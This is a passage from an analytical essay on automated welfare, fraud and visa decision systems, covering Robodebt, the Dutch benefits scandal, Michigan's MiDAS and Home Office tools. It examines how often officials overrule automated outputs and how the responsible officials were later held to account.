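In August 2020 the first parliamentary committee asked for documents, and Palmen supplied her memo again. The employee collecting the documents did not pass it on, because the request covered only those that had reached the deputy director-general or someone higher. That limit was bound to exclude warnings that lower managers had stopped. The memo became public only because members of parliament found a reference to it in the discarded briefing paper. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën released a redacted version in October 2020, writing in the accompanying letter that Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament, had requested it. In the same letter (also held in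 a copy from the Dutch tax administration, Belastingdienst, 2020), the state secretary acknowledged that critical signals from staff had received attention far too late.

### How much deference explains

Saying "I assumed that someone had checked" is convenient for a witness. McBride's account has independent support, because the anti-corruption investigation established that Withnell had misled him. Bundy's account rests mostly on her own word. Holmes did not accept Campbell's explanation at all.

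Deference explains the behaviour of people in the middle of these organisations best. Taylor and Craig Simpson could see from individual files that the method was wrong, but managers had told Simpson that policy was not his concern. Senior policy officials, reviewers and Ombudsman's staff had the authority to ask awkward questions, but they mostly saw summaries and other people's assurances. They had less reason than the compliance officers to suspect a problem, and more to lose from causing a delay.

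Deference is a weaker explanation for what the Dutch managers did. It looks more like they were postponing an expensive decision than trusting that someone else had checked. Their own specialist had told them what was wrong, and their minutes show that they believed at least part of it. They still waited for the Ombudsman, although they already expected him to be critical.

### The objections that worked

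Mason's 2014 email and the Solicitor-General's 2019 advice made much the same legal point almost five years apart. The government stopped relying solely on averages about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice. He was far more senior than Mason, and by then people with averaged debts had taken the government to court. In March 2019 government lawyers had already told DHS that the *Masterton* case "does not appear to be hopeless". Holmes called this a roundabout way of saying that the case might succeed.

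DHS tried to end *Masterton* by reducing the applicant's debt to zero, as it had done in the tribunal cases. The effect of *Amato* was harder to limit to one person because the Federal Court's declaration was public and dealt with what averaged data could prove. Others with averaged debts could rely on the same reasoning.

A court also helped to change the Dutch office's position. On 24 April 2019 the Council of State annulled another decision to stop a parent's benefit, and officials whom PwC interviewed saw this as the start of the turnaround. In May the director-general of the tax administration asked a team leader to review the Hawaï file. On 4 June the team leader reported that the original investigation had been unsound and that the records were too fragmented and incomplete to justify what the office had done to the parents. Snel heard this the same day. Officials rewrote a letter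 they were about to send to parliament, and a week later Snel met some of the parents.

Palmen had examined the same file two years earlier, but her advice had to pass through managers responsible for the decisions she criticised. The director-general had asked for the team leader's review and was waiting for the result. That probably helped, but the reviews also reached different conclusions about the original case against the agency. Palmen had still considered it strong, whereas the team leader found that it lacked a proper basis. By 2019 the office also faced much more pressure from parliament and the press.

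Objections about procedure succeeded more easily. The Dutch benefits office had abandoned soft stops by mid-2016, before Palmen wrote her memo. DHS took up the Commonwealth Ombudsman's advice on helping recipients obtain evidence. These changes were useful, but they did not require DHS to give up averaging or the Dutch office to give up all-or-nothing recovery.

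## How often officials overrule automated outputs

DHS had no estimate of how many averaged debts were too high, so it could not say how many wrong ones its staff had let through. The US state of Michigan did count the wrong accusations after a computer system there accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud.

### Michigan's second look at its fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan relied mostly on a system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment benefit claims. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases. Government Technology reports that Michigan charged claimants quadruple penalties for fraud, the highest in the country, and took money from their wages and tax refunds.

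In 2016 the state re-examined 22,427 of these cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to the union body Michigan Building Trades. These figures are the source of the 93 per cent error rate in the headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The computer had decided the 22,427 cases on its own. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) then turned to roughly 28,000 others that the computer had identified but that had "some level of staff involvement". By August 2017 the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or 70 per cent, WKAR (2017) reported.

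These totals allow a rough estimate of how often findings that involved staff were wrong. If the final count includes the first 22,427 cases, the later reviews covered about 39,600 cases and reversed about 23,000 of them. The agency had described only 28,000 cases, and it isn't clear what the other 11,600 or so were. The error rate for findings that involved staff was about 41 per cent if reviewers reversed all of the extra cases, and about 82 per cent if they reversed none. If the extra cases were fully automated and were reversed at the same rate as the first 22,427, it was about 44 per cent.

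So findings that staff had handled were probably wrong less often than the others, though still at a rate that no benefits office could defend. Human checking may explain the difference, but several other factors could too.

Nobody assigned cases to staff at random. An employee may have handled a case because the claimant had answered a letter, for example, and claimants who answer letters may differ from those who don't. Bad data may also have affected one group more than the other. Government Technology found signs in appeal judges' decisions and internal records of a problem moving records into MiDAS from a 30-year-old mainframe, which agency officials would neither confirm nor deny. If the damaged records went mostly to the automated cases, those cases would have had a higher error rate even if an employee had read each one.

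Reversals are also an imperfect measure of mistakes. The later reviewers worked under heavy public criticism, and they may have cancelled some findings because the file held too little evidence, whatever the claimant had done. WKAR reports that the final review covered people who had not appealed, so it probably missed many of the people most certain of their innocence. "Some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a few keystrokes to a full investigation.

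Michigan had a financial reason not to look for mistakes. The state kept penalties and interest from fraud cases in a special fund. According to Michigan Public, the fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature had just taken $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

In August 2015 Michigan's agency stopped letting the system decide fraud cases. Trained staff made every finding and contacted the claimant or the employer if they needed more information. Michigan introduced human decisions and better evidence at the same time, so even a large fall in wrong findings would not show which change had helped. The manual version of Robodebt, which used officers but not employers' evidence, suggests that the evidence matters a great deal.

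### Why an override rate alone proves little

The Michigan reviewers reopened cases that the agency had treated as settled. Most organisations don't do this and are likely to have the override rate instead. A low rate could mean that the system is nearly always right or that officials approve whatever appears on the screen.

Three invented offices show the difficulty. Each reviews 1,000 automated outputs.

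| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the system | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| Outputs that officials overrule | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs among those overruled | 15 | 20 | 100 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Error rate among accepted outputs | 0.5% | 29% | 25% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 10 | 280 | 300 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but officials in A catch three-quarters of a small number of errors. Officials in B miss 280 of 300 errors, and all 280 are issued as decisions.

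Office C's officials correct 100 wrong outputs but also overturn 100 right ones, so they leave as many wrong decisions as the system would have made without them. Their override rate is ten times as high, which makes the office look the most vigilant. A manager who responded to a scandal by demanding more overrides could easily produce the same result in Office B.

The most useful extra figure is the error rate among accepted outputs. To measure it, a reviewer must rework a random sample of accepted cases from the original evidence, without knowing the first official's decision. This need not take long, since in a sample of 100 accepted cases a reviewer would expect to find about 29 errors in Office B and probably none or one in Office A. The reviewer needs better evidence than the official had. A reviewer who checked Robodebt debts against only the same annual totals would have found the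 arithmetic correct and passed nearly all of them.

Time per case is easier to collect, since most case-handling software records when an official opens and closes a file. A long time doesn't show that the official reviewed the case carefully, because they may have been on the phone about something else. Very short times are more informative, because an official can't read bank statements and call an employer in three minutes.

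An office can also plant wrong outputs in the queue and stop them before they reach the public. This measures attention directly, since the office knows how many errors it planted. Officials in Office B would presumably catch about 7 per cent of the planted errors, the same share as they catch of real ones. The planted errors have to resemble real mistakes. The office should also include correct outputs that look suspicious, because without them the test would overrate Office C.

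When the office plants errors to test officials, it should also record separately whether they noticed each error and whether they could act on it. Craig Simpson saw what was wrong but had instructions to proceed, so he would have passed only the first part of such a test.

### Visa ratings and minutes per decision

The British Home Office, the interior ministry, introduced a "streaming tool" for visa applications in 2015. Clerks entered each application, and the tool ran through yes-or-no questions and rated it Green (low risk), Amber (medium risk) or Red (high risk). An entry clearance officer then decided whether to issue the visa. David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, gives unusually complete figures for how officers decided and how much time they had in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017).

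Managers set a benchmark for how many decisions a trained officer should finish in a day, which varied with the rating. The figures below are for visit visas decided in Croydon, south London, in January and February 2017. The minutes per decision are calculated by dividing a working day of seven and a half hours by the benchmark, assuming the officer did nothing else.

| Rating | Applications decided | Refused | Daily benchmark | Minutes per decision |
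|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 | 6 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 | 13 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 | 18 |

If refusing a Green application or approving a Red one counts as overruling the tool, officers overruled it in about 18 per cent of Green and Red cases. They went against nearly half of the Red ratings but fewer than one in 25 of the Green ones. The Red figure is good evidence that officers did not simply follow the tool's ratings. A Red rating was only supposed to mean that refusal was more likely, so even a perfectly accurate tool would have rated some deserving applicants Red.

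The Green figure is as ambiguous as the 2 per cent in Offices A and B. The tool may have correctly identified people who nearly always qualified, or officers with six minutes per application may have seen the word "Green" and looked no further. Bolt worried about the second possibility, which he called confirmation bias, an unconscious reluctance to look for evidence that contradicts the rating. He thought demanding targets might make this bias worse and that the tool could in practice become a decision-making tool.

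The refusal rates don't show whether the ratings were accurate, because the tool also affected how closely officers examined each application. Officers had three times as long for a Red application as for a Green one. Amber and Red applications also went through extra checks, which the Home Office called enrichment and which could include verifying documents, telephoning an employer or interviewing the applicant's sponsor. If officers had given every Green application 18 minutes and a phone call, they would probably have found reasons to refuse more than 3.6 per cent of them.

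In Croydon, someone accidentally deleted a question from the tool temporarily, and some applications that would normally have been rated Green were rated Amber, which made more work for staff. Comparing the refusal rate for those applications with the usual refusal rate for Green applications would show how much the label and the extra scrutiny changed the result.

Officers in Istanbul were faster, averaging 137 decisions a day in November 2016. This was well above any of the office's benchmarks for visit visas and left just over three minutes per decision. Senior managers told inspectors that they had borrowed some decision makers from elsewhere and that staff may have worked slightly longer days, so the true time per decision was probably a little higher. Bolt concluded that even an experienced officer would have little time to consider the evidence carefully, especially for Amber or Red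 applications. He did not say the benchmarks were wrong, because he had no basis for judging the right number.

The Croydon office was short of permanent staff, and officers there repeatedly told inspectors that it cared about quantity and not quality. One described an email from a manager who wanted better figures but offered no coaching on how to get them. The pressure on these visa officers resembled Simpson's, but they had real power to decide cases, and their benchmark was easier to live with than a public ranking.

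The review rules gave officers another reason to agree with the rating. A manager had to review any decision that went against it, such as a Green refusal or a Red approval, but decisions that matched it needed no such review. Croydon had five managers to check more than 3,600 contrary decisions in two months, or about 18 per manager every working day. Approved Green applications, by far the largest group, mostly went unchecked, so an officer who missed something in one of them was unlikely to hear about it.

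Often nobody could have checked the decision later. Official guidance told staff not to keep copies of documents when they approved a Green application. In other cases they were supposed to keep the relevant papers, but inspectors found 47 Croydon files and 14 Istanbul files with none. Croydon managers said this was because the benchmarks allowed no time for photocopying. A volume target can therefore prevent anyone from measuring the harm it does, because an independent reviewer needs those documents to tell whether the decision was right.

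Staff and managers in both offices said they understood that the rating was only a guide. But when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. That justification is circular if the officer who made the decision had also relied on the rating.

UK Visas and Immigration, the responsible part of the Home Office, strongly rejected Bolt's concern. Three years later, in *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, Bolt (2020) was confident that officers assessed Red applications individually and felt comfortable approving them. He was less sure about Green applications. Croydon staff told inspectors that they now approved 99.5 per cent of these, while the daily targets remained and managers had little capacity to check. Careful officials could override only one in 200 Green ratings, but Bolt could not show that the staff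 had taken such care.

A Robodebt officer who accepted the output without checking it sent someone a false debt, whereas a Home Office officer who did the same with a Green rating gave the applicant a visa, and any mistake weakened border control. Applicants with a Red rating had the most to fear, but their cases received closer scrutiny. Wrongful refusals do not show up in the data because the person never visits, while a visitor admitted by mistake may overstay and be recorded as a breach.

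The Home Office updated the tool with data on immigration breaches and feedback from its decision makers, which created the same danger as retraining the Dutch risk model. In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove challenged the tool in court, arguing that it discriminated by race and contained feedback loops that could lead to more discriminatory decisions. The Home Office withdrew it that August.

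*An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) examined what had replaced an earlier sorting system that used nationality. The first replacement used four questions about the applicant's travel history, spending, employment and length of stay. Applicants who met three of the four conditions went to a more junior decision maker. A later version again used nationality to select some applicants for closer examination, with a minister's authorisation. By the time of the inspection, staff were sorting applications into "complex" and "non-complex". Neal, then the chief inspector, sampled 100 records and observed staff at work. He judged that officers were, overall, deciding applications on their merits, but found too little routine checking of whether the new sorting worked.

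### When disagreeing takes more work

Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends what immigration enforcement officials might do next in a case. The Home Office told Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, that the tool saves staff from searching for the next record or action to consider and leaves them more time for casework. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training materials that refer to recommendations about deportation, conditions of immigration bail and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens.

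Officials must give an explanation when they reject one of these recommendations, but not when they accept it. Privacy International argues that this pushes staff towards acceptance, and in August 2025 it complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, which concerns electronic monitoring. The group opposes the system, but the rule itself clearly treats the two choices differently. Under a volume target, accepting a recommendation gives officials more time for the next case and leaves no written explanation for a supervisor to criticise.

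There are reasonable arguments for requiring officials to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation. Officials can have bad reasons, such as a dislike of the person concerned or a type of hunch that has often been wrong. Designers can also use the explanations to find where the tool is failing. An office like the hypothetical Office C, which overrules as many correct outputs as wrong ones, would benefit from the rule.

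But these arguments also apply to acceptance. If a wrong recommendation could lead to someone's deportation, the official's reason for accepting it is at least as important. Requiring reasons in every case would probably produce stock phrases. Visa inspectors found this in Croydon, where officers used generic notes that did not reflect the individual application. The Home Office could instead take a random sample of cases and require officials to explain their decisions in full before they see the tool's recommendation. This would show what officials think without the tool's influence.

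A low override rate for IPIC would be even harder to interpret than one for the visa tool. It could mean that the recommendations are good, that officials don't read them properly, or that officials disagree with them but accept them to avoid having to explain why.

### Influence before the score

Officials can also change an automated result without overruling it. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups by "employment potential". A job centre employee interviewed each person at a computer, and the answers produced a score that determined the person's group and, in turn, what kinds of help they could apply for. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in the first group, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

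The software accepted only fixed answers to questions that sounded open. For example, it offered 22 answers to "What is the main obstacle for returning to the job market". Someone held back by a mixture of illness, debts and no bus service had to fit under one of them, and an employee who knew roughly how the scoring worked could choose the answer that led to the more useful group. An override rate would not include this, because the employee changed the input and then accepted the output.

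This kind of influence can help or hurt people. An employee might steer a sympathetic client towards training and a difficult one towards a group with less support. The employee would not have to explain either choice, and the record would show only an answer and a score.

Unemployed people would have found it hard to correct a mistake. HIIG notes that applicants did not know how the mechanism worked, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling shut many of them out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Without appeals, the job centre loses one of its few routine ways of learning that a profile was wrong.

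### What experiments have found

In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong because they wrote it. They can therefore measure how often people follow bad advice despite having evidence against it, which was not possible in Croydon or Istanbul.

Psychologists call one explanation of rubber-stamping automation bias. *Computer Says No* (2021), a review of research on algorithmic decision support, describes this as accepting a system's incorrect advice without questioning it or looking for more information. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it came from a computer. Both could occur in the same office, and their effects on its override rate would partly cancel out.

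Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people defer to algorithms in particular or to advice in general. They showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias, which would have led the first group to follow the prediction more often.

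That result shows that participants gave the algorithm's advice no special weight, but they could still have followed both human and algorithmic advice too readily. Elizabeth Bundy's assumption that colleagues had resolved Robodebt's legal problems would have been just as mistaken if officials had calculated every debt by hand.

In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow or resist advice depending on whether it fits a stereotype. Again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

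Automation bias and selective adherence need different remedies. An official with automation bias accepts too many outputs and may do better with more time or a warning about the system's errors. An official who adheres selectively may already read each file, and may use any extra time to find fault with the files of people they distrust. Suppose officials overrule 20 out of 100 unfavourable outputs for Dutch-born parents and 5 out of 100 for immigrant parents. The overall override rate of 12.5 per cent looks healthy, and someone has to calculate the rate for each group to see the discrimination.

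Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and of biased algorithms. That's plausible, but civil servants who had been reading about the scandal would also have known which answer looked bad in a study involving ethnicity. We can't infer from this result how officials in the benefits office behaved before the scandal.

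*‘Just like I thought’*, a related experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime, found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment. It also tested whether explaining a recommendation increased their trust, and found no effect. Relying on their own judgment may lead officers to reject faulty recommendations, but it may also lead them to reject sound ones if their judgment is bad. The results cast some doubt on the idea that Dutch benefits officials would have made fairer decisions if they had known what lay behind a family's score, since that information might only have confirmed what some of them already thought.

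Professional training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group less susceptible to the bias and better calibrated in their views of AI. People who enter a military academy also differ from the public in other ways, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference. The paper also warns that reducing automation bias doesn't automatically reduce algorithm aversion, and that harm from military AI can originate in senior leaders' decisions even if no individual operator is biased. Robodebt was a civilian case in which the harm originated in senior leaders' decisions.

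None of these experiments isolates caseload. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the source of the advice and the teacher's background, the police study varied the recommendation and the explanation, and the military study compared two populations. Older research offers more direct evidence on pressure. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure appeared to increase overreliance on decision support. *Computer Says No* cites work by Lyell and Coiera (2017) on reducing automation bias by lowering people's cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands at one time.

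Cognitive load is different from caseload. An officer with five complicated pay histories may have a heavy cognitive load and a light caseload, while one with 75 simple visa applications may have the reverse. Simplifying the screen would help the first officer, but the second needs fewer applications. Researchers would need a different experiment to find out how many fewer. They could randomly assign officials with the same powers and evidence to targets of, say, five, eight or 12 cases a day, plant errors in the files, and count how many the officials caught at each target. The experiment would have to run for weeks, because people can work carefully at an unreasonable pace for an afternoon.

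Both reviews also report that people who expect to answer for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. According to *Computer Says No*, they examine their decisions more thoroughly and take in more information. But the effect depends on what they have to answer for. Simpson and his colleagues had to answer for how many debts they raised. An official who expects questions only about slow work or a rejected recommendation has little reason to look for errors in the outputs they accept.

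## Who was held responsible in Australia and the Netherlands

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits affair, but in August 2026 the finance ministry saw no reason to investigate further which officials were responsible for unlawful practices. No minister resigned over Robodebt in Australia, but inquiries into individual officials concluded that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct and that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

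### The Royal Commission's referrals

Commissioner Holmes criticised ministers as well as officials in the public part of her report. She judged, for example, that Alan Tudge had abused his power as human services minister by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme. But the government that ran Robodebt had lost the election in May 2022, three months before she began work, so none of the ministers she criticised still held a ministerial post.

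In her sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC): Scott Morrison, by then a former prime minister, and the officials Kathryn Campbell, Mark Withnell, Serena Wilson, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. To refer them, she needed only to think that the information might raise a "corruption issue", according to the NACC.

Her findings about the five officials were much firmer than that threshold required. She wrote that Musolino, the chief counsel of DHS, had dishonestly withheld advice that averaging was unlawful, because she expected that senior executives would not want it. She was more cautious about Morrison, and thought the evidence raised the question of whether he had known that the Cabinet proposal was misleading or had dishonestly avoided asking. The NACC later cleared both Musolino and Morrison of corruption.

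### Ninety-seven breaches and four sanctions

The Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) finished its work first, in September 2024. Stephen Sedgwick examined current and former employees, and Penny Shakespeare examined former department heads. They assessed whether each person had met the standards of the Code of Conduct, which include care, diligence and integrity. Carelessness can breach the Code, so the reviewers did not have to show that anyone had committed a crime or acted dishonestly. Of the 16 people referred to them, 12 had breached the Code, a total of 97 times.

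The APSC's account of the outcome gives no names, but the Public Service Commissioner separately named Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had run DHS one after the other. It is not publicly known how senior most of the other ten were.

Only the four of the 12 who still worked for the government received a sanction. Their penalties ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*, two independent advisers recommended the penalties and the head of each person's agency decided on them. Australian law also allows an agency to dismiss an employee for breaching the Code, but none of the four was dismissed.

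The other eight had left and could not be sanctioned, because every available sanction affects a person's job, rank or pay. Several people resigned or retired before or during the inquiries. Anyone who left during an inquiry could still receive a finding.

Former staff were among the 16 because it had seemed unfair to investigate only the people who had stayed. This made the findings more equal, but the penalties remained unequal. An employee who had stayed could be demoted for a few breaches, while a former department head with more breaches lost only reputation. The ten people the Commissioner did not name may not have lost much reputation either, since future employers outside government might never learn of the findings.

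The APSC said the wellbeing of the people under inquiry was a continual priority, particularly because those who had testified to the Royal Commission had faced so much public attention. That concern is proper in any disciplinary process, but it left people who had received false demands unable to find out which officials had been at fault, or for what.

### The decision not to investigate, and its reversal

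The NACC initially decided to take no action on any of Holmes's six referrals. A deputy commissioner made the decision on 16 April 2024 in place of the commissioner, who had declared a conflict of interest concerning one of the six people. The NACC announced the decision that June.

Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that hundreds of members of the public complained to the Inspector, who oversees the NACC. She examined how the NACC had reached the decision and concluded that the commissioner had mishandled his conflict of interest through a mistake of law or fact. Under the NACC's governing statute this was "officer misconduct", a term that evidently covers honest errors. In October 2024 she recommended that he hand the matter to someone else, and in December he appointed Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, to reconsider it.

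Nettle decided in February 2025 that the conduct alleged in all six referrals met the legal definition of corrupt conduct and was potentially serious. If prosecutors could prove the conduct, it might amount to dishonestly influencing a public official, which carried up to five years in prison at the time. A lesser offence, giving false or misleading information to the government, carried up to 12 months.

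Nettle also said an investigation would be worthwhile whatever it found. It might produce enough admissible evidence to prosecute someone. If it didn't produce enough to establish the alleged conduct, the NACC could publish that result, which would help to clear the person's name. The investigation began on 4 April 2025, almost a year after the first refusal. For two of the six people, the result was neither of those Nettle had described.

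### Two findings of corruption

Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner who had not taken part in the first decision, led the investigation. She heard the six people and 33 other witnesses in private over 35 days between August and October 2025. She considered public hearings but decided the case did not meet the legal threshold for them.

Kilgour could find that someone had engaged in corrupt conduct only if reasonably satisfied of it on the balance of probabilities. Australian courts require stronger evidence for more serious allegations, a rule they trace to the 1938 divorce case *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, so a bare 51 per cent probability would not have been enough. The conduct also had to affect the honest or impartial work of a public official, or involve a breach of public trust. This test is narrower than the one in the Code of Conduct, which helps explain how Campbell could breach the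 Code without being corrupt.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its conclusions on 11 March 2026.

| Person and post at the time | Holmes's sealed finding | The NACC's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, DHS | Knew that the Cabinet proposal left out averaging and its legal problem, and did nothing to inform ministers | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading DSS officials in 2015 |
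| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, DSS | Knowingly acted in a way that misled, or was meant to mislead, the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, DSS | Knowingly acted in a way that misled, or was meant to mislead, the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, DHS | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
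| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, DHS | Took part in misleading a Cabinet committee, and tried to keep the Ombudsman from learning that the scheme was unlawful | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Had received a warning about the law, and may have known that the proposal was misleading | No corrupt conduct |

The NACC and the Royal Commission disagreed about more than the four people Kilgour cleared. Holmes faulted Withnell for leaving Cabinet uninformed, but the NACC's corruption finding against him concerns what he told officials at another department while they were drafting the proposal. Holmes also made almost identical findings against Wilson and Halbert over the same meeting and the same letter to the Ombudsman, but Kilgour reached opposite conclusions about the two women.

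Some allegations were hard to prove, including one against Campbell. Holmes found that around June 2017 Campbell had told a PwC employee not to deliver the firm's written report on the scheme. The report was nearly complete, and DHS paid the rest of the fee without receiving it. The NACC demanded every document in which PwC had recorded such an instruction. PwC handed over eight documents, none of which recorded one. Campbell could have given the instruction aloud, so the lack of a record doesn't settle the question, but it left the NACC relying largely on people's memories of a conversation eight years earlier.

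### Whether Morrison should have noticed

Holmes and Kilgour disagreed most clearly about how much a minister must check for himself. In February 2015 Morrison signed a departmental minute about the proposal. Holmes took the minute to mean that averaging would need a change in the law, and that the two departments were committed to developing the necessary legislation for him. She held that when the March proposal to Cabinet left the legislation out, Morrison did nothing to find out what had happened to it.

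Kilgour did not accept that Morrison "should have realised" that the proposal was misleading. Morrison (2026) quotes her reasoning in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*. She reasoned that ministers were expected to rely on their departments' advice and that he had done so. She blamed DHS, and especially DSS, for not telling him and his colleagues that the law had to change.

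Her argument is fairly strong on corruption. Morrison was taking 51 proposals to the committee, and when the warning disappeared between February and March, he might well have thought officials had solved the problem. But the argument is weaker as a defence of how he did his job. Unlike the other ministers in the room, he had seen the earlier document, and he could have found out what had happened by asking one question.

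Morrison overstates how far Kilgour's report supports him. Holmes had rejected his evidence that officials told him DHS had an established practice of averaging when a recipient did not respond. Morrison points out that the NACC heard evidence of a long-standing practice of averaging "as a last resort". That supports part of what he said, but Robodebt had made averaging the default for people who did not answer a letter.

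He also states that the scheme's implementation began after he left the portfolio. That is true of the online version, but the manual version started in July 2015, when he was still the minister. He is right that officials came up with the idea.

Monash Lens argues that the outcome lets ministers escape responsibility through plausible deniability, since a minister can always say, "I was not advised." The same article describes senior officials as insecure in their jobs and keen to please ministers. If both points are right, a minister can make it known that he wants savings, officials can leave the legal obstacle out of their advice, and he can then cite their omission in his defence. Kilgour's test would cover a minister who knew about the omission, but not one whose officials had learned what he preferred not to hear.

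### Why nobody was charged

The NACC can compel people to answer questions even when the answers incriminate them, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them in a criminal trial, a protection known as use immunity. Without this power, the NACC might never have obtained the key admissions from Withnell and Wilson, but using it made those admissions inadmissible against them. The NACC thought the remaining evidence could not prove an offence by either of them beyond reasonable doubt.

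Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, called the decision "grossly disappointing but not surprising" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026). In 2017, just after her maternity leave, Centrelink took 11,500 dollars from her bank account without warning, although she had agreed to a payment plan. The money equalled six months' wages, and afterwards she could not afford medical care for her daughter. She said she did not expect anyone to take responsibility, because that was "the culture we're breeding".

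A prosecution that was likely to fail would not have given her much accountability either. It might have let two people with corruption findings against them claim that a court had vindicated them. But the NACC could have sent the admissible documents to the prosecutors and left the decision to them, since judging the chances of a conviction is their job. Deciding the matter itself invited suspicion that it had been lenient with senior people, which it had particular reason to avoid after first refusing to investigate.

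It is unclear whether either official will suffer anything beyond damage to their reputation. The NACC made no recommendations because, it said, the government had already changed its budget process and its dealings with the Ombudsman in response to the Royal Commission. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek said they would now table Holmes's sealed chapter in parliament.

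### Who paid for Robodebt

The claimants in the Robodebt class action sued the Commonwealth rather than individual ministers or officials, so the Commonwealth paid. The two settlements, the second agreed in 2025, together provide about 587 million dollars in compensation, on top of refunds and legal costs.

If 587 million dollars were shared equally among the roughly 433,000 people who received unlawful demands, each would get about 1,360 dollars. The real payments vary widely, but for someone in de Somerville's position, that average would be small compared with what Centrelink had taken.

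Taxpayers funded the compensation, including many of the people who received it. The only known financial penalties for individuals were fines for some of the four sanctioned employees and perhaps lost salary for others who were demoted.

### The Dutch resignations

The political consequences for ministers came much sooner in the Netherlands. Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the benefits office, resigned in December 2019. A year later the first parliamentary committee published its report. On 14 January 2021 Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, resigned as leader of the Labour Party. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned the next day, and Eric Wiebes, who had held Snel's post from 2014 to 2017, left government immediately.

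A Dutch minister who loses the confidence of the House must resign, even if the minister did not know about the wrongdoing. This makes resignation a quick form of accountability, because nobody has to prove what a minister read or heard, but it also means that a resignation establishes very little. When the cabinet stepped down, no official body had decided which minister or official was responsible for which decision.

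The cabinet's resignation also had less effect than it seemed to. An election was already due in March 2021, so the cabinet resigned only about two months early, and it stayed on as a caretaker government. Rutte's party won the election, and in January 2022 he became prime minister of a new cabinet.

### Why Dutch prosecutors did not act

On 19 May 2020 the Dutch finance ministry reported suspected crimes at its own tax administration (Eerenberg and Palmen-Schlangen, 2026, *Antwoord Kamervragen over datakluis*). The Public Prosecution Service decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation. In 2022 the appeal court in The Hague rejected a complaint against that decision.

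Prosecutors could not charge the tax administration because it is part of the Dutch State, which is immune from prosecution under long-standing case law. They would have needed a case against individ
s. Officials commit an offence if they demand money they know is not owed. But the highest administrative court had accepted all-or-nothing recovery for years, so officials could plausibly say they had thought the debts were real.

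Prosecutors would probably have found it easier to examine conduct that no court had approved, such as stopping payments before the deadline for documents had passed. But carelessness about a deadline is very different from knowingly demanding money that nobody owed.

The tax administration did acknowledge unlawful conduct in general terms. In March 2021 ministers sent parliament 13 examples of practices in which it had broken the law. Two years later they described, as far as they could, when senior officials and ministers had learned of each one. In July 2026 members of parliament asked the government to establish who had been responsible and what should happen to them. Eerenberg and Palmen-Schlangen referred to the earlier letters and saw no reason to investigate further. The letters help to show who knew about each practice and when, but knowing about a practice, starting it and failing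 to stop it call for different responses.

The data protection authority has fined the tax administration several times in recent years, according to Metro's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). Such a fine moves money from one part of the state to another, and no official pays it personally. In a later check, the authority found that the tax administration still failed to meet the requirements in ten of the 12 areas examined. Among other things, the administration could not show that people had a meaningful part in decisions made with algorithms.

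### Files that the inquiries never saw

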